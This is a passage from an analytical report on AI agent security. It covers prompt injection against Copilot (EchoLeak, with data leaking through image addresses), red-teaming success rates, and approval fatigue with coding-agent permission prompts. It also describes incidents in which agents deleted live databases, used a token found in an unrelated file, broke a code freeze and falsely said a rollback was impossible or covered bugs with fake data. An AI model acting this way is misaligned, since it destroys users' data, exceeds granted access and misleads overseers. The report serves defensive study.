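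Microsoft's repair reportedly included options that restrict Copilot's use of outside emails. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting solution would need either a redesign that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, or extra controls around each agent. A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another chain of flaws in the same product. The Next Web reported that it could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files after a single click on a genuine Microsoft link. SearchLeak began differently from EchoLeak, but in both cases Copilot had access to the data and there was a way to get it out.

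### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warned about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and external communication, because the untrusted content can trick the agent into sending the private data to an attacker. Later AWS and SANS guidance includes the same warning.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) develops the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

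- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. This makes Meta's rule broader than the trifecta. If an injected email tells an assistant to delete a company's files, no data leaves the company, so the trifecta doesn't apply, but the Rule of Two does. An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions.

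Copilot had all three parts of the trifecta, but a designer might not have noticed the third, a way to send data out. Someone listing Copilot's tools would have found access to an outsider's email (A) and private files (B), but no tool for sending anything, and could have concluded that the assistant complied with the Rule of Two. However, data could leave through the software that displayed the answer. NVIDIA's warning about plugins that display formatted text concerns the same kind of hidden route. Both tests require counting every route by which the whole system can contact the outside world, including those the model's developers never thought of as tools.

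If Microsoft had removed the untrusted content by preventing Copilot from reading mail from outside the company, the attacker's email would never have reached the model. But employees would also have lost help with messages from customers and suppliers, which is much of the reason for having an email assistant. Outside text can also reach the model indirectly, for example when a colleague pastes a customer's message into a shared document. Meta suggests filtering an agent's data by who wrote it, which would help in that case only if the pasted text kept a record of its original author.

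Removing the private data is difficult because outside mail is often private too. Reddy and Gujral propose that each answer draw on either internal or outside material, never both. An injected email could then distort a summary of outside mail but could not reach the company's internal plans. However, a message from one supplier could still expose another supplier's prices if Copilot read both together, so the separation would also have to apply between senders.

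Removing the ability to send data out seems the best option for an assistant like Copilot, because it could still read everything. Meta's example of a travel assistant has the necessary control, since it can visit web addresses from trusted sources but not ones it constructs itself. EchoLeak depended on an address that the model had constructed. Even if Copilot couldn't send data out, an injected email could make it give false information, such as a fraudulent bank account number for a supplier. Meta treats misinformation as less serious and does not expect its rule to prevent it, but the harm might be serious if an employee used that number to pay an invoice.

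Reddy and Gujral also favour controls on outgoing data. In their table of defences, a strict browser policy or a person's approval stops the automatic leak, but labelling outside text as untrusted does not. These judgements are theoretical, since Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack. The paper is also inconsistent about separating sources. Its main text says that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outsiders to answer internal questions, but the table marks a similar restriction as failing to stop the leak. The main text is more plausible, because an email that never enters the prompt cannot influence the answer.

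Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could search the open web and then lose its ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the agent may already have read an attacker's instructions on the web, and restoring communication would let it send internal data to the attacker.

### How many attacks, and how many succeed

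EchoLeak showed that this kind of theft was possible, but one flaw is little evidence of how often attackers try it. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) looked for attempts on the public web. The researchers searched for typical injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as security articles that quoted injections to explain them. To filter these out, the researchers used Google's Gemini model to assess whether the text was suspiciously out of place, then checked the results by hand.

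Many of the real injections were also fairly innocent. Some website owners told AI assistants to change their tone as a joke or to add useful context to a summary. Others wanted assistants to promote their business or tried to keep AI agents off their site. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and several sites contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer. Google judged that the deletion commands were unlikely to work and that most of the people responsible were experimenting or playing pranks.

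Malicious injection attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not measure how many succeeded. The archive leaves out most social media and has no private email, so the study could not have detected an attack like EchoLeak. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns on the web either. Forcepoint did find the same injection templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

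Attack success rates come mainly from red-teaming, in which people or programs attack agents on purpose. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes.

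Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails. The participant controlled part of one thing the agent would read, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final message also had to conceal what had happened.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. They succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). By type of agent, they succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that used ordinary software tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents.

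The success rate per attempt makes the strongest models look safer than they were. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others, but an attacker who can send many emails needs only one to work. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

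Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound, since participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. An EchoLeak attacker would have had to guess what the employee might ask. But the averages include beginners' attempts and abandoned ideas, so a skilled attacker with the same information would probably do better. The rates also come from agents that could take actions, and a read-only assistant might be easier or harder to manipulate.

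Automated benchmarks give different figures again. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that injections compromised an average of 19.6% of attacked runs according to an AI judge, and 15.4% according to a rule-based check. The gap was much wider for some models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AI judge reported 3.2% and the rule-based check 11.4%. A company choosing between models should therefore be careful when comparing rates from different tests, or even from different scoring methods in the same test.

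Newer models resist known attacks much better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a set of successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further public challenge against agents in the software that customers use.

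Attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many published defences that stopped fixed attacks, so low success rates for old attacks do not show that developers have solved the problem. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested models against AI attackers in 100 artificial scenarios. The attackers tried to make the models take a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording somebody's vital signs during a tutoring session. Because the action was harmless, the test measured a model's ability to ignore planted instructions separately from its ability to recognise danger. Even models that had seemed robust followed the instructions, and every model's resistance fell as the attackers became more capable. The researchers had turned off Gemini's external protections, so the results apply to the models and not directly to Google's products.

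### Why manipulation matters most when an agent can do little

A read-only assistant has few ways to cause serious harm by itself, since it cannot delete a mailbox or pay an invoice. But an outsider can exploit its access and supply what it lacks, a use for the data and somewhere to send it. Without an attacker, Copilot would have had no reason to put a confidential figure into an image address, and if it had done so by accident, probably nobody would have collected it.

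This has more to do with low agency than with low autonomy. The fraud monitor in Huang's example starts its own work, but it too has few ways to do damage without help. If the assistant had been more autonomous, the main difference would have been that the EchoLeak attacker would not have had to wait for an employee to ask a suitable question.

Errors can still cause problems at this level without an attacker. Meta lists agent mistakes, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and excessive privileges among the dangers that its Rule of Two does not address. Suppose somebody accidentally shares a folder of salary records with the whole company. An employee asks Copilot about pay, and the answer includes a colleague's salary. The Rule of Two would not have prevented this disclosure. Fixing the problem means correcting the folder's permissions. The damage is likely to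 be smaller than in a theft, because the information stays inside the company unless the employee passes it on.

Ordinary errors are probably much more common than successful attacks. With no attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 75 out of 100 for usefulness in INFUSE, so it fell well short of doing every task properly. When the researchers attacked it, the AI judge found it compromised in 8.4% of runs. Most failed tasks do less harm than a stolen mailbox, and a person reading a bad answer may notice the mistake before acting on it. But with EchoLeak, the data would have left as soon as the answer appeared on screen.

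So manipulation is the main threat to a read-only assistant if the concern is theft or deliberate sabotage, but the assistant's own mistakes may be a greater threat if people act on its answers without checking them. A hospital that used one to summarise patients' records, for example, might reasonably worry more about a summary that omits an allergy than about a hostile email.

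## Coding agents that ask permission, and users who stop checking

Copilot did not ask permission before answering a question, because an answer normally changes nothing. Coding agents edit files and run commands, so many show a permission prompt, which describes the next action and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before every file change and shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Used that way, Claude Code is at about Scope 2 on the AWS scale. But many users approve nearly every request or turn the prompts off.

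### How people use Claude Code

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions between late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions and compare new users with experienced ones. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the service that other companies use to build on Anthropic's models, but could not link these into sessions. The researchers could not read the conversations because of privacy rules, so they had Claude classify them.

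People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January, that figure had risen to more than 45 minutes, before falling somewhat. Some agents now work through the night; a customer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started one at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m.

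*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study by Stanford researchers, analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one turn in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users.

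The two studies disagree about how often the agent stops to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Early adopters who publish their logs may not be typical, but the disagreement matters because an agent's questions can protect a user who has turned off permission prompts.

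### What the prompts catch

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they think about some requests.

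Anthropic attributes much of the problem to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It studied this with 1,053 paid participants, who did coding work in a test environment without knowing which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 participants, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

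The testers weren't risking their own work, so developers might be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to stop asking for manual approval by default.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their instructions, such as reading private messages. But 7 of the 18 actions exceeded the instructions, so participants had frequent reasons to refuse, and the prompts explained each action in plain language.

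A coding agent's user may see dozens of routine commands before a dangerous one, and may not be able to tell what a command does by reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks ordinary, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. The paper analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval.

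Many developers also say they approve agents' requests without checking them closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the code cannot make up for this, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

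Knowing about the risks did not seem to make people more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses a coding agent on 220 working days a year, with these figures:

- **Requests:** the agent asks for permission 100 times a day. This is an assumption. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so it would mean a request about every two and a half minutes.
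- **Approval rate:** the developer approves 97% of requests, the rate Anthropic reported.
- **Harmful requests:** 1% of requests would do some harm if approved. This is also an assumption.
- **Catch rate:** the developer refuses half of the harmful requests, again an assumption.

The agent makes 100 × 0.01 = 1 harmful request a day, and the developer approves half of these, or one every two days and 110 a year. The developer refuses three requests a day, but on average only 0.5 of those are harmful.

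The approval rate is a poor measure of how well the review works. A perfect reviewer who refused every harmful request and nothing else would approve 99% of requests and look less strict than this developer. To know whether its approval step works, a company has to measure the share of harmful requests that people catch. The table keeps the number of harmful requests the same and changes only the catch rate.

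| Reviewer | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests passed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yan's participants who approved every action | 59.6% | 89 |
| Developer in the example | 50% | 110 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 13.6% | 190 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 209 |
| Nobody | 0% | 220 |

The assumed 1% is the least certain number here. For comparison, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex, of which 720 needed approval. An automatic reviewer refused 7 of the 720, or about 1%, but some of those refusals may have been false alarms. Most harmful requests would probably do minor damage that the developer could undo. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

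Now suppose the developer tires of the prompts and permanently allows all Python commands, which removes 60 of the 100 daily requests. If the harmful requests are spread evenly across the 100, the developer sees only 0.4 of them a day and catches 0.2. The other 0.8 a day get through, or 176 a year, even though the developer checks each remaining prompt as carefully as before.

### Autonomy that nobody chose

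Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules allowed either any command or programs, such as Python, that can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off entirely. The security company UpGuard found similarly broad permissions in 18,470 settings files that developers had posted on GitHub. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a small study in which 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts.

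OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file let Codex start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

Suppose a company's security team accepts a coding agent because a person will approve every command. The threat model lists the agent as Scope 2, and the risk ratings depend on that. If a developer then turns on automatic approval, the agent moves to Scope 3, where it acts without confirmation. If the developer goes home and leaves it running, nobody is supervising it.

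Approving prompts by reflex, which AWS warned about, has much the same effect without anyone changing a setting. The logs will still record that a named person authorised every command, so an auditor may conclude that the control works. A supplier can also change the default. Since August 2026, Anthropic has started new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans in auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most prompts. Anthropic notifies users, and administrators can set a different default, but a company that misses the notice could be running a different system from the one its security team assessed.

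These are cases of unintended autonomy, although the term fits less well when a lone developer knowingly turns off the permission prompts. In each case, people removed a limit or stopped enforcing it, and the model need not have a wrong goal. By contrast, OpenAI's test agents broke through a limit themselves when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

Users who stop checking approval prompts lose protection against several threats at once. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake about what an action will affect, an attacker has manipulated it, or it has a goal of its own. The company says it does not currently see the last of these in practice. In one example from its incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody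 else. A user could have stopped this at the approval prompt, but only by reading it instead of approving by reflex.

A threat model that lists human approval of each action as a safeguard should also state how often reviewers catch harmful requests, who can turn the approval prompts off, and what still protects the system if they do. The security team needs to check which settings people actually use. Logs would help, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing their agents' actions.

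Companies can use sandboxes to reduce permission prompts without giving up all protection. In the OpenAI sample, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. This approach depends on somebody configuring the sandbox correctly.

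Fewer prompts may not make people read the remaining ones more carefully. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among participants who were asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because the first group was asked only about the kinds of action it had chosen to review.

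Auto mode gives the remaining decisions to a classifier, which judges each action using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A company that adopts auto mode moves to Scope 3, but it can do so deliberately and assess the classifier as a control.

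### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic interprets its usage data more favourably. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, so they may have moved from checking each step to watching the agent's work and stepping in when necessary. This could be better oversight, since someone following the whole task may notice that the agent is solving the wrong problem even when each command looks reasonable. Anthropic therefore argues against requiring approval for every action, and its testers' poor performance later strengthened that argument.

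In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their reasons had more to do with the quality of the work than with safety. While 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

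Watching the agent also works only if the user sees a problem in time, and a command that deletes files can finish in under a second. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, usually after the agent had finished. Users can still have bad code fixed at that point, but they can't undo the leak of a password.

The higher interruption rate also doesn't prove that people watch more closely as they gain experience. Those who reach 750 sessions are unusually heavy users, and may have differed from other users from the start. They may also give the agent longer tasks. If a new user's turn contained 10 actions and an experienced user's contained 20, interrupting 5% and 9% of turns would mean that the new user interrupted once every 200 actions and the experienced user once every 222.

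Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is some evidence that the classifier does better than typical manual approval, although people may choose different modes for different kinds of work. The comparison does not show whether watching the agent is safer than approving its actions, because the classifier checked actions in auto mode even when nobody was watching.

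A version of the experiment with the 1,053 testers could address that question directly. Researchers would let the agent run without permission prompts, insert a simulated dangerous command, and count how many users stopped the command before it would have done damage.

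## Two coding agents and deleted data: one attacked, one not

In the same week of July 2025, two coding agents were involved in incidents that threatened or destroyed users' data. An outsider planted instructions in Amazon's Q Developer extension to wipe users' computers, but the attack apparently destroyed nothing. Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database without any outsider's involvement, though the customer got the data back.

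### Wiping instructions in Amazon's extension

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Amazon keeps the extension's code in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose changes. On 17 July 2025, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of the extension, which contained a hacker's code. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that this code included a prompt telling the assistant to return the user's computer almost to its factory condition and to delete files and cloud resources. The prompt also told the assistant to keep running until it had finished, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

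AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held a GitHub token (a kind of password for software) with overly broad permissions. The hacker used the token to add the code to the repository, and the next release automatically included it.

Accounts of the earlier steps differ. The hacker claimed to have proposed a change on 13 July and then received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon’s AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025) dates the proposal to late June and says Amazon approved it without spotting the commands. AWS doesn't mention an approval. AWS had the best access to the logs, but it had a reason not to mention a reviewer's mistake.

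The instructions almost certainly never took effect. AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error stopped it from working. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the official vulnerability record as published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that the planted code did run when a developer opened the extension. However, the error made its call to Q's command-line program fail, so the prompt never reached the model. The hacker claims to have broken the code on purpose to test whether Amazon would admit to poor security, but no public evidence confirms or rules this out.

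AWS's notice does not give the number of installations for the malicious version, 1.84.0. Some reports imply that nearly a million developers received it, but SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 installations is a running total for all versions of the extension.

AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew the release and issued version 1.85.0. In its first notice, on 23 July, AWS said only that somebody had attempted a "potentially unapproved code modification". Two days later, it acknowledged in an updated notice that the malicious code had gone out to users. McLaughlin, writing in The Information, judged that AWS had failed the hacker's test of openness.

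### A live database at Replit

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, had been using it for about nine days when the agent deleted his application's live database. He reported the loss on 18 July. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

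The agent could act without asking for confirmation, which puts it at about Scope 3 on the AWS scale. It could reach the live data because Replit used one database for both development and the finished application, which Lemkin had not realised. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but only as text in the conversation. Replit had no setting that would make the agent's commands fail during a freeze.

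The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. On 19 July, Lemkin found that the rollback did work, according to a Register article reproduced in the AI Incident Database as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented in its quick-start guide that a rollback reverses database changes.

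Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Masad announced separate development and production databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could also consult the company's documentation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that they still did not enforce a freeze.

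SaaStr says Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but some of them may have been about a different problem, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings just after describing that problem.

The exact cause of the deletion is also unclear. SaaStr says the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries returned nothing, which matches what the agent wrote. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested a more specific possibility in an offline copy of the situation, with a code freeze and a user who reports a broken search function. The project's tests recreated a table in the live database, so an agent that ran them to check its repair would wipe the 1,206 records.

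Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs. The 15 control runs, in which the tests used a temporary database, lost no records. This is good evidence that a shared database can cause such a deletion, but it does not establish which command Replit's agent ran. The Register reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database, which makes the proposed explanation more plausible.

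### Three questions

Three questions show how the incidents differ. The prompt planted in Amazon Q never reached the model, so the answers for that incident describe what would have happened if the code had worked.

| Question | Amazon Q | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Would the harm vanish if the adversary were removed? | Yes | No, because there was no adversary |
| Was the action within the permissions granted? | Yes for the credentials, which were the developer's own; no for the developer's wishes | Yes for the credentials; no for the user's instructions |
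| Was the agent pursuing the task it was given? | No, it would have pursued the hacker's | Probably |

The answers about permissions are split because "permission" can mean either what an agent's credentials let it do or what its user's instructions allow. At Replit, the agent's credentials let it delete the data. The user's instructions forbade the deletion, but no technical control enforced them. A threat model should record both kinds of permission, because an agent can do harm without setting off an alarm by taking actions that its credentials allow but its instructions forbid.

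The question about the task is also harder than it looks for Amazon Q. In EchoLeak, the attacker's instructions arrived in an email that Copilot retrieved. Amazon's extension would have passed the hacker's prompt directly to the assistant as if it were an ordinary request, so the assistant could have wiped the developer's files while following its apparent instructions perfectly.

### Error, misreading and misalignment

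An agent may go wrong for several reasons even when there is no adversary. In a plain error, it has the right goal and understands its instructions but gets a fact wrong, such as which database a command will change. In a misreading, it knows the facts but misunderstands the instructions, for example by thinking that a code freeze covers the program but not the data.

Goal misalignment in the broad sense includes misreading instructions. In the narrow sense, the agent knows the facts and understands the instructions but pursues a different goal. One way to tell these faults apart is to ask what would have stopped the agent. Better information would prevent a factual mistake and clearer wording would prevent a misreading, but neither would reliably stop an agent with a conflicting goal.

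The evidence from Replit best fits the explanation that the agent made a simple error about the database and failed to follow a clear instruction. Anthropic describes almost the same situation as its example of an honest mistake, where an agent thinks a shared resource is only for testing.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues also points towards error. After each tool output, they added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would drop the production database. The warning reduced harm in all five models, to a rate of 2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the harm remained when they only repeated the rule or stated the fact without its consequence. This suggests that the models often failed to work out what a command would do. The results cover many replications and newer models, so they are only indirect evidence about Replit's agent.

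A mistake about the database does not explain why the agent was changing anything during a freeze. It may have misread a request for help as an exception to the freeze, or the freeze instruction may have lost its influence during a long session. Wang and colleagues mention an assistant built with OpenClaw that was supposed only to suggest deletions. It lost that instruction when it condensed its conversation history, and then deleted more than 200 emails. There is no public evidence that the same thing happened at Replit, but the agent there did break the freeze again on 20 July.

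The best argument for misalignment is Lemkin's separate complaint that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports. If it did, it was making unfinished work look successful, which resembles reward hacking. But deleting the database did not make any work look finished, and nothing else suggests that the agent had a goal the deletion would serve.

### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

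Many accounts of the incident rely on the agent's own explanation. It wrote that it had panicked and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". Like any language model, the agent generated its explanation from the text in its context, which by then included an angry user's complaints. The explanation may be correct, but it is not a record of what caused the deletion.

The agent had also just been wrong about the rollback, which Lemkin could check. There is even less reason to trust its statement about panic, because nobody can check it. The false statement about the rollback does not prove that the agent was trying to deceive Lemkin, since it had no access to Replit's documentation at the time.

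Agents in other incidents have also given poor accounts of the damage they did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the incident reports where its reaction was known, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small open models on database tasks that contained hazards. The agents left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting. At least 4% of the reports they wrote missed or denied the change.

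Investigators should therefore rely on the commands an agent ran and the state of the system afterwards. Wang and colleagues did this in their replications, using a program to check the database for evidence of harm.

### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage bookings. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

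The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when a credential did not match. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and included the live database and its backups.

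The next day, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data and offered no way to restrict it. Railway says in Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens were available, but admits that the choice wasn't obvious. Both sides had reputations to protect, but they agree that the token gave access to the whole account and that Railway's system deleted the data immediately.

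The three questions give much the same answers as for Replit:

- **Adversary:** there was none, so removing one would change nothing.
- **Permissions:** the token allowed the deletion, but PocketOS had not given it to the agent for this task. Crane also says the project's rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested.
- **Task:** the agent was probably still trying to fix the staging problem, by means its user would have rejected.

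PocketOS is a clearer case of unintended autonomy than Replit because its agent went looking for extra access, while Replit's platform had connected its agent to the live database. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. One of Anthropic's examples, published a month before the deletion, is an agent that uses a credential it happens to find.

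The agent may also have made a plain error. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but that explanation is as unreliable as the one from Replit's agent. The search for a token and the unrequested deletion are better evidence because they do not depend on the agent's own account.

### Threat modelling without an attacker

An analyst usually estimates the likelihood of an attack partly from the attacker's motive, skill and costs. For Amazon Q, the analyst could ask who would want to wipe developers' computers and what they would gain. The Replit and PocketOS incidents had no attacker, so the analyst has to estimate how often an agent encounters a hazard and how often it then causes harm.

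Wang and colleagues found that five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs that contained the hazard. If a company runs 2,000 agent sessions a month and one in 200 involves a hazard such as a shared database, it has ten hazardous sessions a month. At the rates in the study, two or three of them would cause harm. The real number could be much lower, because the researchers chose hazards that had already caused reported incidents.

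Records of past incidents leave out the agents that ran without trouble, so they cannot supply the missing rate. They do show that accidents are a large part of the problem. Wang and colleagues examined 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests, and 62 had no attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) found a more even split among 184 records of actual harm, of which 87 were safety failures with no adversary and 92 were attacks. Wang and colleagues counted only harm that came from an agent's own action, while the registry also covers attacks on AI systems and harm that came from people acting on AI output.

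Unlike accidents, attackers can also adapt to defences. An approval step that misses one dangerous command in a hundred might be acceptable if accidents are the only risk. But an attacker can keep trying until a command gets through, or work out which commands the reviewer tends to miss.

In the Amazon case, AWS could close the attacker's entry point by revoking the token. The Replit case had no attacker, so the analyst needs to look for hazards inside the system, such as a test that changes live data or a powerful token in an ordinary file. Defences against prompt injection are little help here because they are built to detect planted instructions. All five models caused more harm in the replications without an attacker than in those of prompt injection.

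Checking credentials does not help much either. Amazon's hacker used somebody else's token, so there was an intruder to detect. Replit's agent had valid access throughout, and at PocketOS, Railway received a properly authenticated request and treated it like one from any other program. A monitoring system could have caught the Replit and PocketOS deletions only by looking at what the commands would do.

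### Controls that reduce both harms

Keeping production access separate from development would have helped in both July incidents. With a separate development database, Replit's agent would have deleted only test data. If the code planted in Amazon's agent had worked, it could have deleted any cloud resources that the developer's credentials allowed. A developer without access to live systems might have lost the files on a laptop, but the company's service would have kept running.

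Limiting an agent's permissions helps when the limits exclude the harmful action. Kaya and colleagues tested setups that mostly prevented agents from deleting whole tables but allowed them to delete rows. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other database systems, these limits hardly changed the loss of original data. Instructions the researchers had planted in the data caused between a third and a little over half of that loss, and the rest happened without them. The attacks and the accidents both depended on permission to delete rows, so removing it would have reduced both.

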